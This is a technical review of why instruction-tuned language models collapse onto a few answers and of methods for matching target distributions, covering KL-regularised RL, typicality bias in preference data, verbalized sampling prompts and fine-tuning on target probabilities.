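# Training language models to output calibrated, diffuse distributions over answers

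## Why tuned models repeat themselves, and how a match to a target is measured

A large language model generates text by random draws, so the same request can produce different answers. This is desirable for many requests, such as "name a city", "roll a die" and "answer this survey question as a resident of Ohio", which have more than one acceptable answer. Some requests also fix how often each answer should appear. These frequencies form the *target distribution*, which may come from the request itself, a mathematical law or data about people. The model's *sampling distribution* is how often each answer actually appears when someone runs the same prompt many times independently. Here, a model is calibrated when the two distributions agree. "Calibrated" more often means that a model's confidence matches its accuracy, which is a separate property.

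Chatbots miss a target distribution mostly by repeating themselves. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 repeatedly outputs "Valparaíso, Chile" when a user wants a random city, and that 59 percent of the stories in a dataset from the older GPT-4 begin with "Once upon a time". Researchers use the term *mode collapse* when a model concentrates on a few answers even though many others are valid.

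### Sampling, base models and tuned models

Models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the model computes a score $z_i$ for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

$T$ is the temperature. At $T=1$ the software draws the next token from the model's own probabilities, unaltered. A lower temperature sharpens them and a higher one flattens them. The new token then joins the text and the model computes fresh probabilities for the next position, so the probability of a whole answer is a product:

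$$p(y\mid x)=\prod_{t} p(y_t\mid y_{<t},x)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $y_{<t}$ is the answer so far. Suppose "Val" has probability 0.6 as the first token, "paraíso" 0.9 after that, and ", Chile" 0.95 after that. The full answer then has probability $0.6 \times 0.9 \times 0.95 \approx 0.51$, and the remaining 0.49 is split among all other outputs, including other cities and invalid answers.

Raising the temperature is a limited remedy for repetition, and Banayeeanzade and colleagues found two reasons why in a study of 14 models. Models do not reliably rank valid tokens above invalid ones, and they concentrate probability on a few valid tokens while leaving the rest in a long tail among the invalid ones. They call these failures of "order calibration" and "shape calibration". A higher temperature moves much of the freed probability into that tail, where a good part of it goes to invalid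 tokens. The study treats all valid answers as equally desirable, so its notion of calibration differs from matching a target. Temperature also never changes which of two tokens is more likely, which is a problem when frequencies matter.

A *base model* has learned only to predict text. Developers then train it further to follow requests, usually in stages. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example responses. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains it on pairs of responses in which one is marked as better. Reinforcement learning (RL) raises the probability of responses that earn a high score from a program or a second model. The result is an *instruction-tuned model*. Many of the experiments on calibrated output use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weight matrices and trains a small correction to each. Each correction is the product of two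 thin matrices, so training takes less memory and computation than updating every weight.

*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) compares stories by base and tuned models from several model families, all opening with "Once upon a time". The tuned models' stories varied far less in meaning, even when the prompt asked for a brainstorm first or for several different stories at once. In most comparisons, larger tuned models wrote less varied stories than smaller ones.

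### When the frequencies matter

Someone who generates synthetic training data with a model, for example, may need a fixed mixture of languages, solution strategies, styles or demographic attributes. *MaD-RL* (Kulkarni, Vepuri and colleagues, 2026) was written with these uses in mind. A model that can write in five languages but nearly always writes in English does not supply the required mixture.

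Lack of variety is also a problem in simulated polls, where researchers use models as stand-ins for survey respondents. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) cites earlier work in which synthetic respondents reproduced aggregate patterns but suppressed differences between individuals and groups. If 62 percent of a population favours a measure and all the simulated respondents do, the poll gets the majority view right but overstates support and can't show who disagrees.

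Some agents ought to be unpredictable. If a program that should audit 30 percent of otherwise identical insurance claims always makes the same choice, claimants can exploit it. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) tested whether six models could choose between two actions with a specified probability. When told to choose each action half the time and answer immediately, Qwen3.8 chose the action named in the instruction 66.5 percent of the time, Gemma 4 75.2 percent and Nemotron 81.0 percent. When the models could see their earlier choices, five of the six chose it 49 to 55 percent of the time, but they did so by switching actions in 80 to 99 percent of consecutive decisions, whereas a fair coin would switch in half. At unequal probabilities, the frontier models chose the same action almost every time.

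A tool that draws random numbers almost removed the problem. The three frontier models used it in every decision, and when the probabilities were unequal they took the less likely action 179, 178 and 168 times out of 960, against an expected 166. An external tool is therefore an easy fix for a short list of actions with known probabilities. It does not work for stories, or for opinions whose frequencies nobody has recorded, because it needs a list of options and a probability for each.

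### Four properties of a model's answers

*Validity* is the share of outputs that are acceptable answers. *Coverage* is how much of the set of valid answers the model reaches. A model is *diffuse* when its probability is spread over many valid answers, and it has *faithful frequencies* when each answer appears as often as the target requires. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) distinguish coverage from what they call distributional alignment, which requires a target probability for each output. To measure coverage, they take 100 samples at temperature 1 on tasks where a program can check correctness, and count the different valid answers, a number they call the *yield*.

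Suppose a survey asks whether a city should spend more, the same or less on its parks, and 60 percent of residents say "more", 30 percent "the same" and 10 percent "less". A model that gives each answer a third of the time produces only valid answers, covers all three and is as diffuse as possible, but it overstates the share of residents who want less spending as a third instead of a tenth. Conversely, if the target is 98 to 2, a model that matches it will look collapsed to anyone who only counts different answers.

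*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,100 prompts with many good answers to test how many meaningfully different responses a model gives in ten samples at temperature 1. A trained classifier groups responses that would serve a user equally well, and a second score combines novelty with quality. In early 2025, GPT-4o averaged 2.88 distinct responses out of ten and Claude 3 Opus 2.04, while the small Gemma 2 2B averaged 5.66. Those models are now old, but the test is still used. It measures coverage and diffuseness along with quality, and when the target is uneven, a model that matches it less well can get a higher count. On the parks question, ten draws from the model that answers in equal thirds contain 2.95 different answers on average, while ten draws from a model that matches the target exactly contain 2.62.

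### Measuring the distance from a target

Write $P$ for the target distribution and $Q$ for the model's sampling distribution. Four measures recur in this literature.

*Total variation* is the share of probability that must move between answers to turn $Q$ into $P$. It runs from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for no overlap.

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\sum_y |P(y)-Q(y)|$$

*KL divergence* measures how much one distribution differs from another. For each answer, take the logarithm of its probability under the first distribution divided by its probability under the second; KL divergence is the average of this value over answers drawn from the first. It is zero only when the distributions are identical, has no upper limit, and can change if the two distributions are swapped.

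$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_y P(y)\ln\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

KL divergence is called forward KL when the target comes first, as here, and reverse KL when the model comes first. *Jensen–Shannon divergence* removes the asymmetry by comparing each distribution with the average of the two, $M=(P+Q)/2$, and never exceeds $\ln 2\approx 0.69$.

$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,M)$$

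*Wasserstein distance* also takes account of how far apart the answers are. It is the least total work, probability times distance, needed to reshape one distribution into the other. For answers on an ordered scale with steps of one, it reduces to a sum over the cumulative distributions $F$:

$$W(P,Q)=\sum_k |F_P(k)-F_Q(k)|$$

For the parks question, total variation between the target and the equal-thirds model is half the sum $0.267+0.033+0.233$, or 0.27. Forward KL is $0.6\ln 1.8+0.3\ln 0.9+0.1\ln 0.3=0.20$. The table compares these values with those for a collapsed model that always answers "more".

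| Distance from the 60/30/10 target | Equal thirds | Always "more" |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.27 | 0.40 |
| Forward KL | 0.20 | infinite |
| Reverse KL | 0.24 | 0.51 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Wasserstein | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Forward KL is infinite for the collapsed model because the model never gives two answers that the target requires. Wasserstein distance is the same for both models, because the equal-thirds model moves a large block of residents two steps, from "more" to "less", while the collapsed model mostly moves people one step. The choice of measure therefore partly determines which errors count as serious. The measures are related, though. By Pinsker's inequality, total variation is at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, so a small KL divergence guarantees a small total variation. Skobelev and colleagues use the same inequality to bound errors in collision probability,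 the chance that two independent answers coincide.

Experimenters estimate $Q$ from a finite number of samples, so even a perfect model shows some error. In the two-action experiments of *Do Language Models Mix?*, exact mixing would have shown an error of about 2.5 percentage points at 120 decisions per probability and 1.3 points at 480. Reported failures are usually much larger. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) prompted GPT-4o 200 times with each target distribution at temperature 1, and at least 98 percent of the answers were identical for every target. The model gave A when the target was 70 percent A and 30 percent B, and B when the percentages were swapped, so the instruction changed which single answer came out without producing the mixture. A model's *stated distribution*, the probabilities it writes out when asked, can therefore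 be right while its sampling distribution is badly wrong.

### Why preference training concentrates the answers

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers fit a reward model to people's judgments of responses and then train the language model to earn a high reward. A penalty holds it near a reference model, normally the model as it stood before this stage. If $\pi$ is the distribution over answers under training, $R$ the reward and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty, the objective is

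$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)R(y)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The pressure to collapse comes from the reward term, as *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues; the penalty only pushes back. Without the penalty, the best policy would put all its probability on whichever answer scores highest, however slim its lead. With it, the objective can be rearranged into a constant minus $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$, where

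$$\pi^*(y)=\frac1Z\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

and $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The maximum is therefore at $\pi=\pi^*$: the reference probability times the exponential of reward over beta. DPO, which skips the separate reward model, aims at a distribution of the same form.

If the reference model gives two answers equally often, their rewards differ by 0.1, and $\beta$ is 0.05, the ratio of their probabilities becomes $e^{0.1/0.05}=e^2\approx 7.4$, which turns the 50/50 split into about 88/12. At $\beta=0.01$, the ratio is about 22,000 to 1. The reward gap need not reflect a difference in quality. Human raters tend to favour familiar-sounding text (the typicality bias), which creates reward gaps in favour of answers that were already common.

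In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2025, presented at ICLR 2026), GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues apply this formula with $\beta=0.001$, a value they describe as commonly used. A reward gap of 0.1 then makes the better-scoring answer more than $10^{43}$ times as likely as the other. Even perfect optimization would produce a collapsed model, because the collapsed distribution is the optimum. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the same optimum but concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse, since every answer keeps a probability above zero. The mathematics in both is sound, and the papers differ only in what they count as collapse. In practice, an answer with a one in $10^{43}$ chance will almost certainly never appear in a few hundred samples.

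The other result concerns answers with equal rewards, which are usual when a program marks responses right or wrong. The exponentials cancel, so the ratio between two correct answers in the optimum is the same as in the reference model, for every value of $\beta$. Two correct answers that start at 5 and 95 percent keep that ratio. A reference model that already had the right frequencies would therefore keep them, at least at the theoretical optimum.

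Actual training does worse than the optimum. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for each. Across a range of penalties and random seeds, all but one of the standard runs ended up producing only one of the numbers. Most settled on 1, which the starting model already gave more often. But the optimum would have kept some share for 2, and it cannot explain why a run would settle on 2. The runs likely collapsed because every split between the two numbers earns the same average reward, so only a weak penalty keeps the split from drifting by chance. Kulkarni and colleagues saw something similar when they rewarded only correctness in a model that initially spread its solutions almost evenly over five languages. The model moved mostly to Chinese on one set of mathematics problems and to Spanish on another, although correctness could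 vary with the language in that experiment.

A forward KL penalty can still put nearly all the probability on one answer, although switching to it from reverse KL is a popular suggestion. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the usual intuition that forward KL encourages a model to cover all the peaks of a distribution, while reverse KL encourages it to settle on one. GX-Chen and colleagues show that this intuition does not transfer to a penalty inside a reward objective. The forward penalty has its own optimum, $\beta\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)/(\Lambda-R(y))$, with $\Lambda$ chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. In the two-answer example it gives a milder split of about 81/19 instead of 88/12, but at $\beta=0.001$ it still gives 99.5/0.5.

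Their remedy changes the reward. Two answers end up equally likely when the reward gap exactly offsets the gap in reference probability:

$$R(y_2)-R(y_1)=\beta\,\bigl(\ln\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)-\ln\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)\bigr)$$

If the reference split is 90/10 and $\beta$ is 0.05, a reward bonus of 0.11 on the rarer answer makes the two equally likely. Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA) applies such a bonus to every answer above a quality threshold, using the most likely good answer as the anchor. On the 1-or-2 task, many MARA runs came close to an even split and kept the correct format. On open-ended chat prompts with Qwen3-1.7B, the forward-KL version averaged 4.62 distinct responses, against 4.01 for the starting model and 3.96 and 3.88 for two standard RL methods. A reward model not used in training also scored it higher. The reverse-KL version averaged 4.14, which is within the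 margin of error of the standard methods, and both versions' responses were less varied in meaning than the starting model's, as measured by embeddings. MARA aims to give all good answers equal probability, so it makes a model diffuse. Adding $\beta\ln P(y)$ to the bonus would change the target to an uneven distribution $P$, but this requires knowing $P$.

### The stage at which variety disappears

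None of this shows that reinforcement learning causes most of the loss of variety in practice. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) compared checkpoints of the open Olmo 3 models, whose developers released one after every training stage. They drew 16 responses per prompt on 15 tasks and measured the average distance in meaning between responses, so their results show how diffuse the responses are, not how often each answer appears. They sampled at temperature 0.6, which by itself lowered the base model's variety by about 11 percent. The Olmo 3 "Think" models write out reasoning before they answer, the "Instruct" models answer directly, and the "RL-Zero" models go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

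| Change in semantic variety, as % of the base model's | SFT | DPO | RL | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | – | – | 7 lost in the single stage | 93 |

Supervised fine-tuning, which involves no reward, accounts for the largest loss of variety in both full pipelines. Karouzos and colleagues point to the training data, since the Think models learned from about 2.3 million reasoning examples by only two teacher models, while the Instruct data came from several sources. This comparison is confounded because Instruct fine-tuning started from the Think checkpoint, which had already lost variety, and regained some of it. The order of losses also isn't the same in every model. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) used a different measure and found that variety in the older OLMo-2-7B fell at every stage, including reinforcement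 learning.

RL-Zero's 93 percent came with lower accuracy. Those models solved 50 to 61 percent of grade-school mathematics problems on one attempt, compared with 93 percent for Think and 80 percent for Instruct. Some of the variety that the full pipelines lose is also among wrong answers, and losing it is desirable. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only the correct outputs, less than 10 percent of the narrowing remained on one programming benchmark, but 83 percent remained on a test of following formatting instructions.

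They also suppressed the Think models' written reasoning, to test whether reasoning first had narrowed the answers, and concluded that variety did not recover on any task. Their own summarization figures contradict this. On summaries of Reddit posts, the score rose from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353, and it roughly doubled on two sets of news articles. But the summaries got much worse. On the Reddit posts, a judge model had preferred 38 percent of them to the reference summary, and that share fell to 12.5 percent. On the other twelve tasks, the score changed little or fell.

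## Asking for several answers with their probabilities

A user can also get more varied answers by changing only the prompt. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) proposed asking a model for several answers at once, each with a probability. The method needs no training and no access to the model's internal scores, so it works on commercial chatbots. Training a model to give varied answers is therefore hard to justify unless it works better than this method.

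Their ready-made system prompt tells the model to generate five possible responses to each query, each with its text and a numeric probability, and to "sample at random from the full distribution". An alternative ending replaces that last instruction with one to sample only from the tails of the distribution, where each response has a probability below 0.10. The user's request, such as "Write a short story about a bear", follows unchanged. Collecting 30 stories takes six calls.

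VS has two variants. In VS-CoT, the model reasons in writing before it lists its candidates, and in VS-Multi, it lists them over several turns of one conversation. Zhang and colleagues compared VS and both variants with direct prompting, which makes 30 separate requests for one story, and with a plain list prompt, which asks for five stories without probabilities. Each method had to produce the same total number of responses.

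### Typicality bias

The method grew out of an explanation of mode collapse that puts the blame on the people who rate responses. Psychologists have found that people like things they have met before (the mere-exposure effect) and judge text that is easy to process as more truthful and of higher quality. If raters bring these habits to their work, familiar-sounding responses earn a bonus that has nothing to do with merit. A base model's log probability is a convenient measure of how typical a text is, so Zhang and colleagues write the reward as

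$$R(y)=R_{\mathrm{true}}(y)+\alpha\ln\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$$

where $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias. The optimum of preference training is the reference probability times $e^{R(y)/\beta}$. The bonus contributes a factor $e^{(\alpha/\beta)\ln\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$, which equals $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\alpha/\beta}$, so the optimum becomes

$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\;e^{R_{\mathrm{true}}(y)/\beta}$$

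Among answers of equal true quality, the last factor cancels, leaving the reference distribution raised to a power above 1. This has the same effect as lowering the temperature on whole answers. It happens because biased raters reward equally good answers unequally. With equal rewards, the answers would keep the probability ratios they had in the reference distribution.

The researchers estimated $\alpha$ using HelpSteer, a dataset that rates each response separately for correctness and helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of responses that shared a prompt and a correctness rating, and fitted a logistic model that predicts the more helpful response from the difference in log probability. The estimate was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B Base as the reference model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5 Base, each with a standard error of 0.07. When they used all 28,283 pairs and controlled for correctness, the estimate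 fell to between 0.46 and 0.49. In four other preference datasets, annotators preferred the more probable response in roughly 54 to 62 percent of pairs, although the annotator in one of them was GPT-4.

With $\alpha=0.57$ and an assumed $\beta=0.1$, the exponent is 6.7. Two equally good answers that the base model gives 60 and 40 percent of the time then end up at odds of $1.5^{6.7}\approx 15$ to 1, a split of about 94/6. With $\beta=0.05$, the split is 99/1.

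This arithmetic is only right for answers one token long. The derivation uses the log probability of the whole answer, but the HelpSteer regression used the average per token, so the exponent for an answer of $n$ tokens is $1+\alpha/(n\beta)$. At 100 tokens and $\beta=0.1$, the exponent is 1.057, and the 60/40 split barely changes. With a weaker penalty of $\beta=0.001$, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common, the exponent at 100 tokens is again 6.7. The measured bias can therefore produce severe collapse in long answers only when the penalty is very weak.

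The apparent bias that $\alpha$ measures could also be partly a reasonable preference for good writing. Two equally correct responses can differ in clarity or organization, and the better-written one may well be more probable under a base model.

Bias in preference data also cannot explain all of the variety lost in post-training. Zhang and colleagues measured variety on a poem-writing task using Tulu 3, an open 70-billion-parameter model with a published checkpoint for each training stage. Their score is one minus the average similarity between embeddings of the responses, expressed as a percentage. It fell from 45.4 for the base model to 20.8 after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8 after DPO. The larger drop came before any training on preference data, which agrees with what Karouzos and colleagues found in Olmo 3.

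### One answer, a list or a distribution

Zhang and colleagues base their case for the method on the fact that even a fully collapsed model gives different outputs to different prompts. If a user asks for a joke about coffee, the model returns the most typical joke every time. If the user asks for five jokes, it returns the most typical list of five, and a program that picks one at random gives each joke a probability of one fifth. If the user asks for jokes with probabilities, the model returns the most typical table of jokes and numbers. A program can then draw joke $y_i$ with its stated probability $p_i$, which allows for uneven distributions that a list cannot express. If every stated probability is within $\varepsilon$ of the base model's, every resulting frequency is too.

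The accompanying proof shows that a table *can* hold the base model's distribution. It sets each $p_i$ to the base model's probability, which the authors acknowledge assumes a model accurate enough to supply those numbers. It also assumes that the table contains every possible answer. Their example lists five coffee jokes with probabilities of 0.12, 0.07, 0.15, 0.07 and 0.06, which add up to 0.47. A program has to rescale these probabilities to draw from the table, so the joke at 0.15 comes up 32 percent of the time. The unlisted jokes never come up, even though they make up more than half of the distribution by the model's own numbers.

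The ICML 2026 abstract of *Verbalized Sampling* gives a looser explanation, that asking for a distribution relieves the pressure to produce one typical answer. Asking for a plain list, without probabilities, should also relieve that pressure, so it is the important comparison.

### Gains in variety

The main experiments cover poems, stories and jokes, with 100 prompts for each, 30 responses per prompt and five candidates per call. Claude 3.7 Sonnet graded quality. The table gives averages over nine models for poems and stories and ten for jokes, all from 2025 or earlier.

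| Variety / quality (both out of 100) | One at a time | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 / 61.9 | 18.3 / 61.2 | 21.9 / 61.0 |
| Stories | 22.3 / 59.7 | 29.6 / 56.9 | 34.7 / 56.5 |
| Jokes | 30.0 / 84.0 | 57.5 / 83.9 | 62.5 / 82.8 |

The verbalized sampling paper reports that the method multiplied variety by 1.6 to 2.1 compared with direct prompting. But the plain list achieved 59 percent of that gain for stories, 66 percent for poems and 85 percent for jokes. The more elaborate versions did better on poems, where variety reached 25.8 with VS-CoT and 23.2 with VS-Multi, both with higher quality than direct prompting. On stories, VS-Multi reached 36.0 and lost less than a point of quality.

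Asking for probabilities showed more benefit in human ratings than in embedding-based measurements, at least for stories and poems. Paid annotators rated pairs of responses from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar). Stories averaged 2.74 with direct prompting, 2.76 with a plain list and 3.06 with probabilities, and poems averaged 1.90, 2.07 and 2.39. Jokes averaged 1.83, 2.93 and 3.01, so nearly all of their gain came from asking for a list. The study was small, with ten topics and one model for each kind of writing.

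With verbalized sampling, Tulu 3's variety score stayed at about 30 through the later training stages. After DPO, it was 66.8 percent of the base model's score, compared with 23.8 percent for direct prompting. These figures measure only variety, so the model may still give some kinds of poem far more often than the base model would.

Zhang and colleagues also report that more capable models benefit more, with gains 1.5 to 2 times as large for GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as for their smaller versions. With the basic prompt on poems, however, GPT-4.1 gained 4.6 points while GPT-4.1-mini gained 6.4. Users can increase variety further by lowering the threshold in the prompt, for example by asking only for responses with a probability under 0.05. This moves the output away from the full distribution, so it helps users who want unusual answers but not those who want answers at their proper rates.

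The extra variety can make generated training data more useful. The team had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash write 1,000 competition-style mathematics questions with each method, then fine-tuned three small models on those questions and another model's solutions. The small models' average accuracy on three benchmarks was 32.8 percent before this training. It fell to 30.6 percent with questions from direct prompting, but rose to 34.3 percent with plain lists, 36.1 percent with the basic verbalized prompt and 37.5 percent with VS-Multi.

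### A less favourable comparison with plain lists

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) left verbalized sampling out of the main experiments in *No Single Best Model for Diversity* because it did about as well as, or worse than, simply asking for all the answers. They were studying how to pick the best model for each open-ended question. Their score, "diversity coverage", is the total quality of the distinct answers divided by the highest total possible for that number of answers. It mixes coverage with quality, except on questions with a short fixed answer list, where it is the share of valid answers found.

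They tested the two requests on Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o. One pair of prompts put the instruction in the user's message, and the other put it in a system prompt in the format that Zhang and colleagues had used, but asking for all possible responses instead of five. These are the scores after 50 answers:

| Diversity coverage, % | Fixed answers: plain | Fixed: with probabilities | Open-ended: plain | Open-ended: with probabilities |
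|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, user's message | 88.6 | 89.8 | 10.0 | 9.2 |
| GPT-4o, user's message | 89.8 | 84.3 | 11.0 | 8.7 |
| Llama, system prompt | 72.0 | 79.2 | 8.9 | 9.1 |
| GPT-4o, system prompt | 68.1 | 68.6 | 7.3 | 7.3 |

Asking for probabilities helped Llama on fixed-answer questions, hurt GPT-4o when the instruction was in the user's message, and otherwise changed little. On fixed-answer questions, the position and format of the instruction mattered more than whether it asked for probabilities. With the instruction in the user's message, GPT-4o's deficit had grown after 200 open-ended answers, to 19.6 with probabilities against 24.8 without.

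The two papers do not directly contradict each other. Asking for "all the possible answers you can think of" already pushes a model towards unusual answers, which asking for five does not, so adding probabilities has less room to help. Liu and colleagues also used two fairly weak models, for which the method's developers expect smaller gains. Still, for someone who only wants many different answers and already asks for an exhaustive list, there is little evidence that including probabilities helps. Neither comparison provides evidence about frequencies.

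### What the extra answers cost

Asking for more answers at once increases their variety but lowers their quality. Zhang and colleagues found this for every prompting method when they varied the number of poems requested per call from 1 to 20, though verbalized sampling had the best quality at a given level of variety. Liu and colleagues measured the same trade-off across 18 open models with real user requests from *NoveltyBench*. For a model picked at random, requesting 50 answers one at a time gave an average of 13.7 distinct answers and a quality score of 4.9 out of 10. Requesting them two at a time gave 18.3 distinct answers and a score of 4.5, and requesting them as exhaustive lists gave 27.8 and 3.7. Answers later in a list scored worse than earlier ones. On another set of prompts, answers in exhaustive lists were about a third as long as those requested singly, so their brevity may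 explain part of the decline in quality.

Asking for several answers with their probabilities did not reduce factual accuracy. On 300 questions from SimpleQA, a test of short factual answers, the answer with the highest stated probability was right 32.9 percent of the time, compared with 31.0 percent for direct prompting. VS-CoT scored 34.8 percent, about the same as the 34.2 percent for ordinary step-by-step reasoning. The researchers also tested whether the prompt works as a jailbreak, using 353 harmful requests and six models. The refusal rate fell from 98.2 percent to 97.5 percent, a difference smaller than the variation between models.

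The remaining cost is computation. A user who needs one story pays for five and waits for all of them.

### Whether the frequencies are right

A variety score doesn't depend on the probabilities the model states, so it can't show whether they are accurate. Zhang and colleagues tested the probabilities directly in a small experiment. They asked Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 for every possible answer to "Name a US state", each with its probability, and averaged the stated probabilities over ten trials. As the target distribution, they used how often each state's name occurs in RedPajama, a collection of roughly 900 million web documents that stands in for the models' unpublished training data.

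The KL divergence from the corpus frequencies was 0.12 for Claude and 0.13 for GPT-4.1. A plain list of all 50 states, weighted equally, scores 0.44, so the stated probabilities removed about 70 percent of that divergence. Direct prompting did far worse. Over 500 separate requests, Claude answered California 95 percent of the time, Texas 4.8 percent and Ohio once. Because the other states never appeared, the forward KL is infinite, so the reported 16.2 must come from replacing their zeros with some tiny number.

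A KL divergence of 0.12 is a good match but not an exact one. By Pinsker's inequality, it allows a total variation distance of up to 0.25. Averaging over ten trials also makes the result look better, because KL divergence is convex, so the tables from single calls are on average at least as far from the target as the averaged table. The 0.12 measures how closely a *stated* distribution matches a corpus, and nothing has yet been sampled from that distribution.

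The corpus is also an odd target. The state names that appear most often in it are New York, California, Washington, Texas and Florida. Washington is only thirteenth by population, and presumably appears so often because the capital city and the first president share its name. A user who asks for a random state probably wants each one equally often, while a pollster wants them in proportion to their residents. Matching web text gives neither of them the right frequencies. *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) adds that such a test treats the stated numbers as relative frequencies of answers and doesn't check whether a stated chance of an event is accurate.

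The frequencies of the answers are much further from the corpus. In a second experiment, eight models answered 40 questions of the same type, each with at least 20 valid answers. The researchers counted how often each answer appeared and ignored the stated probabilities. Average KL divergence from the corpus was 14.4 for direct prompting, 4.3 for plain lists and 3.5 for verbalized sampling. The models gave 10, 64 and 67 percent of the valid answers, respectively, and nearly all their answers were correct with each method.

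Part of the remaining error comes from the sampling design, which pooled five calls of 20 answers each to get 100. If no list repeats an answer, each answer can appear at most five times, so none can exceed 5 percent. In general, pooling lists of $k$ different answers caps every frequency at $1/k$. The parks question from the previous section, with its 60/30/10 target, would come out as equal thirds if each list contained all three options exactly once.

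That cap is harmless when the target distribution is uniform, so a die is an easy test. The team collected 600 rolls per method, five per call. Average divergence from a fair die was 0.93 for direct prompting, 0.058 for plain lists and 0.027 for verbalized sampling. A fair die would show about 0.004 over 600 rolls. It is impossible to tell from the pooled count whether the rolls within a list were independent. Five fair rolls all differ only 9 percent of the time, but a model that always listed five different faces could still get a nearly perfect score. The models in *Do Language Models Mix?* got their even totals in a similar way, by alternating.

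To get independent answers at uneven rates, a program can make a fresh call for each answer and draw one candidate according to the stated probabilities. But the prompt includes an instruction to sample candidates at random from the distribution. If the model followed it, weighting the candidates by probability afterwards would count the probabilities twice. With many candidates, a 60/40 target would become 69/31. The states test avoids this problem because its prompt calls for every possible answer.

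There is some evidence that the weights models attach to candidate answers are informative. Jhang asked models how likely a statement was before and after they read a sentence that should raise or lower its probability, and had them give five estimates with weights. In 14 of 15 model configurations, including recent ones such as GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, the weighted average moved further in the right direction than the unweighted average of the same estimates. The data don't specify how far the probability should move, so this doesn't establish that the weights were accurate.

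Simulating donations is a harder test, since the target is human behaviour. In a dataset of real conversations, one person tries to persuade another to give part of a small payment to the charity Save the Children. Zhang and colleagues had nine models play the person being persuaded in 200 of these conversations. At each turn, the model wrote several candidate replies and a program chose one. The researchers then compared the simulated donations with the real ones by measuring the largest gap between their cumulative distributions, which is 0 for a perfect match.

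Direct prompting averaged 0.39 and plain lists 0.29. Verbalized sampling averaged 0.25 when the program chose among five replies according to their stated probabilities, and 0.20 when it gave each reply an equal chance. Equal chances were better for all nine models. Double counting would produce this pattern, but the conditions also differed in that the model decided how many replies to write in the equal-chance version. Either way, the results show no benefit from using the stated probabilities as weights. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model than most of those tested, reached 0.12 without any special prompt after fine-tuning on 739 of the human conversations. Only DeepSeek-R1 with verbalized sampling matched it.

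## Fine-tuning on exact target probabilities

A developer who knows the target distribution can train a model on it directly. In *Forcing Diffuse Distributions out of Language Models*, Zhang, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned three open chatbots to answer requests for random numbers, names, fruits and dates with prescribed probabilities. Before tuning, the models gave badly skewed answers even at temperature 1. When asked for a random first name, Gemma 7B answered "Anya" about 40 percent of the time, although that name did not appear in the researchers' sample of American baby names.

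Verbalized sampling makes the model write a list for every request. Fine-tuning instead changes the probabilities from which the model samples a single answer, so a request to the trained model takes no more compute than an ordinary one.

### A loss weighted by target probabilities

Ordinary supervised fine-tuning shows the model one response to each prompt and raises its probability. Zhang and colleagues instead give each prompt a whole set of valid answers, $\mathcal{T}$, and a target probability $P(y)$ for each answer. If $Q(y)$ is the model's probability for the answer, the loss is

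$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_{y\in\mathcal{T}}P(y)\ln Q(y)$$

This is the usual cross-entropy loss of language modelling, with each answer weighted by how often it ought to appear. Adding and subtracting $\ln P(y)$ shows what it measures:

$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_{y}P(y)\ln\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}-\sum_{y}P(y)\ln P(y)=\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)+H(P)$$

$H(P)$ is the entropy of the target, which measures how spread out it is and equals $\ln n$ for $n$ equally likely answers. (The last line of the paper's derivation mistakenly puts a minus sign before the entropy, but this does not affect the method.) Training cannot change $H(P)$, so it can lower the loss only by lowering the forward KL divergence. For ten equally likely numbers, the loss reaches its minimum of $\ln 10\approx 2.30$ when the model matches the target exactly. Unlike reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, this method has no reward term to move the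 optimum away from the target.

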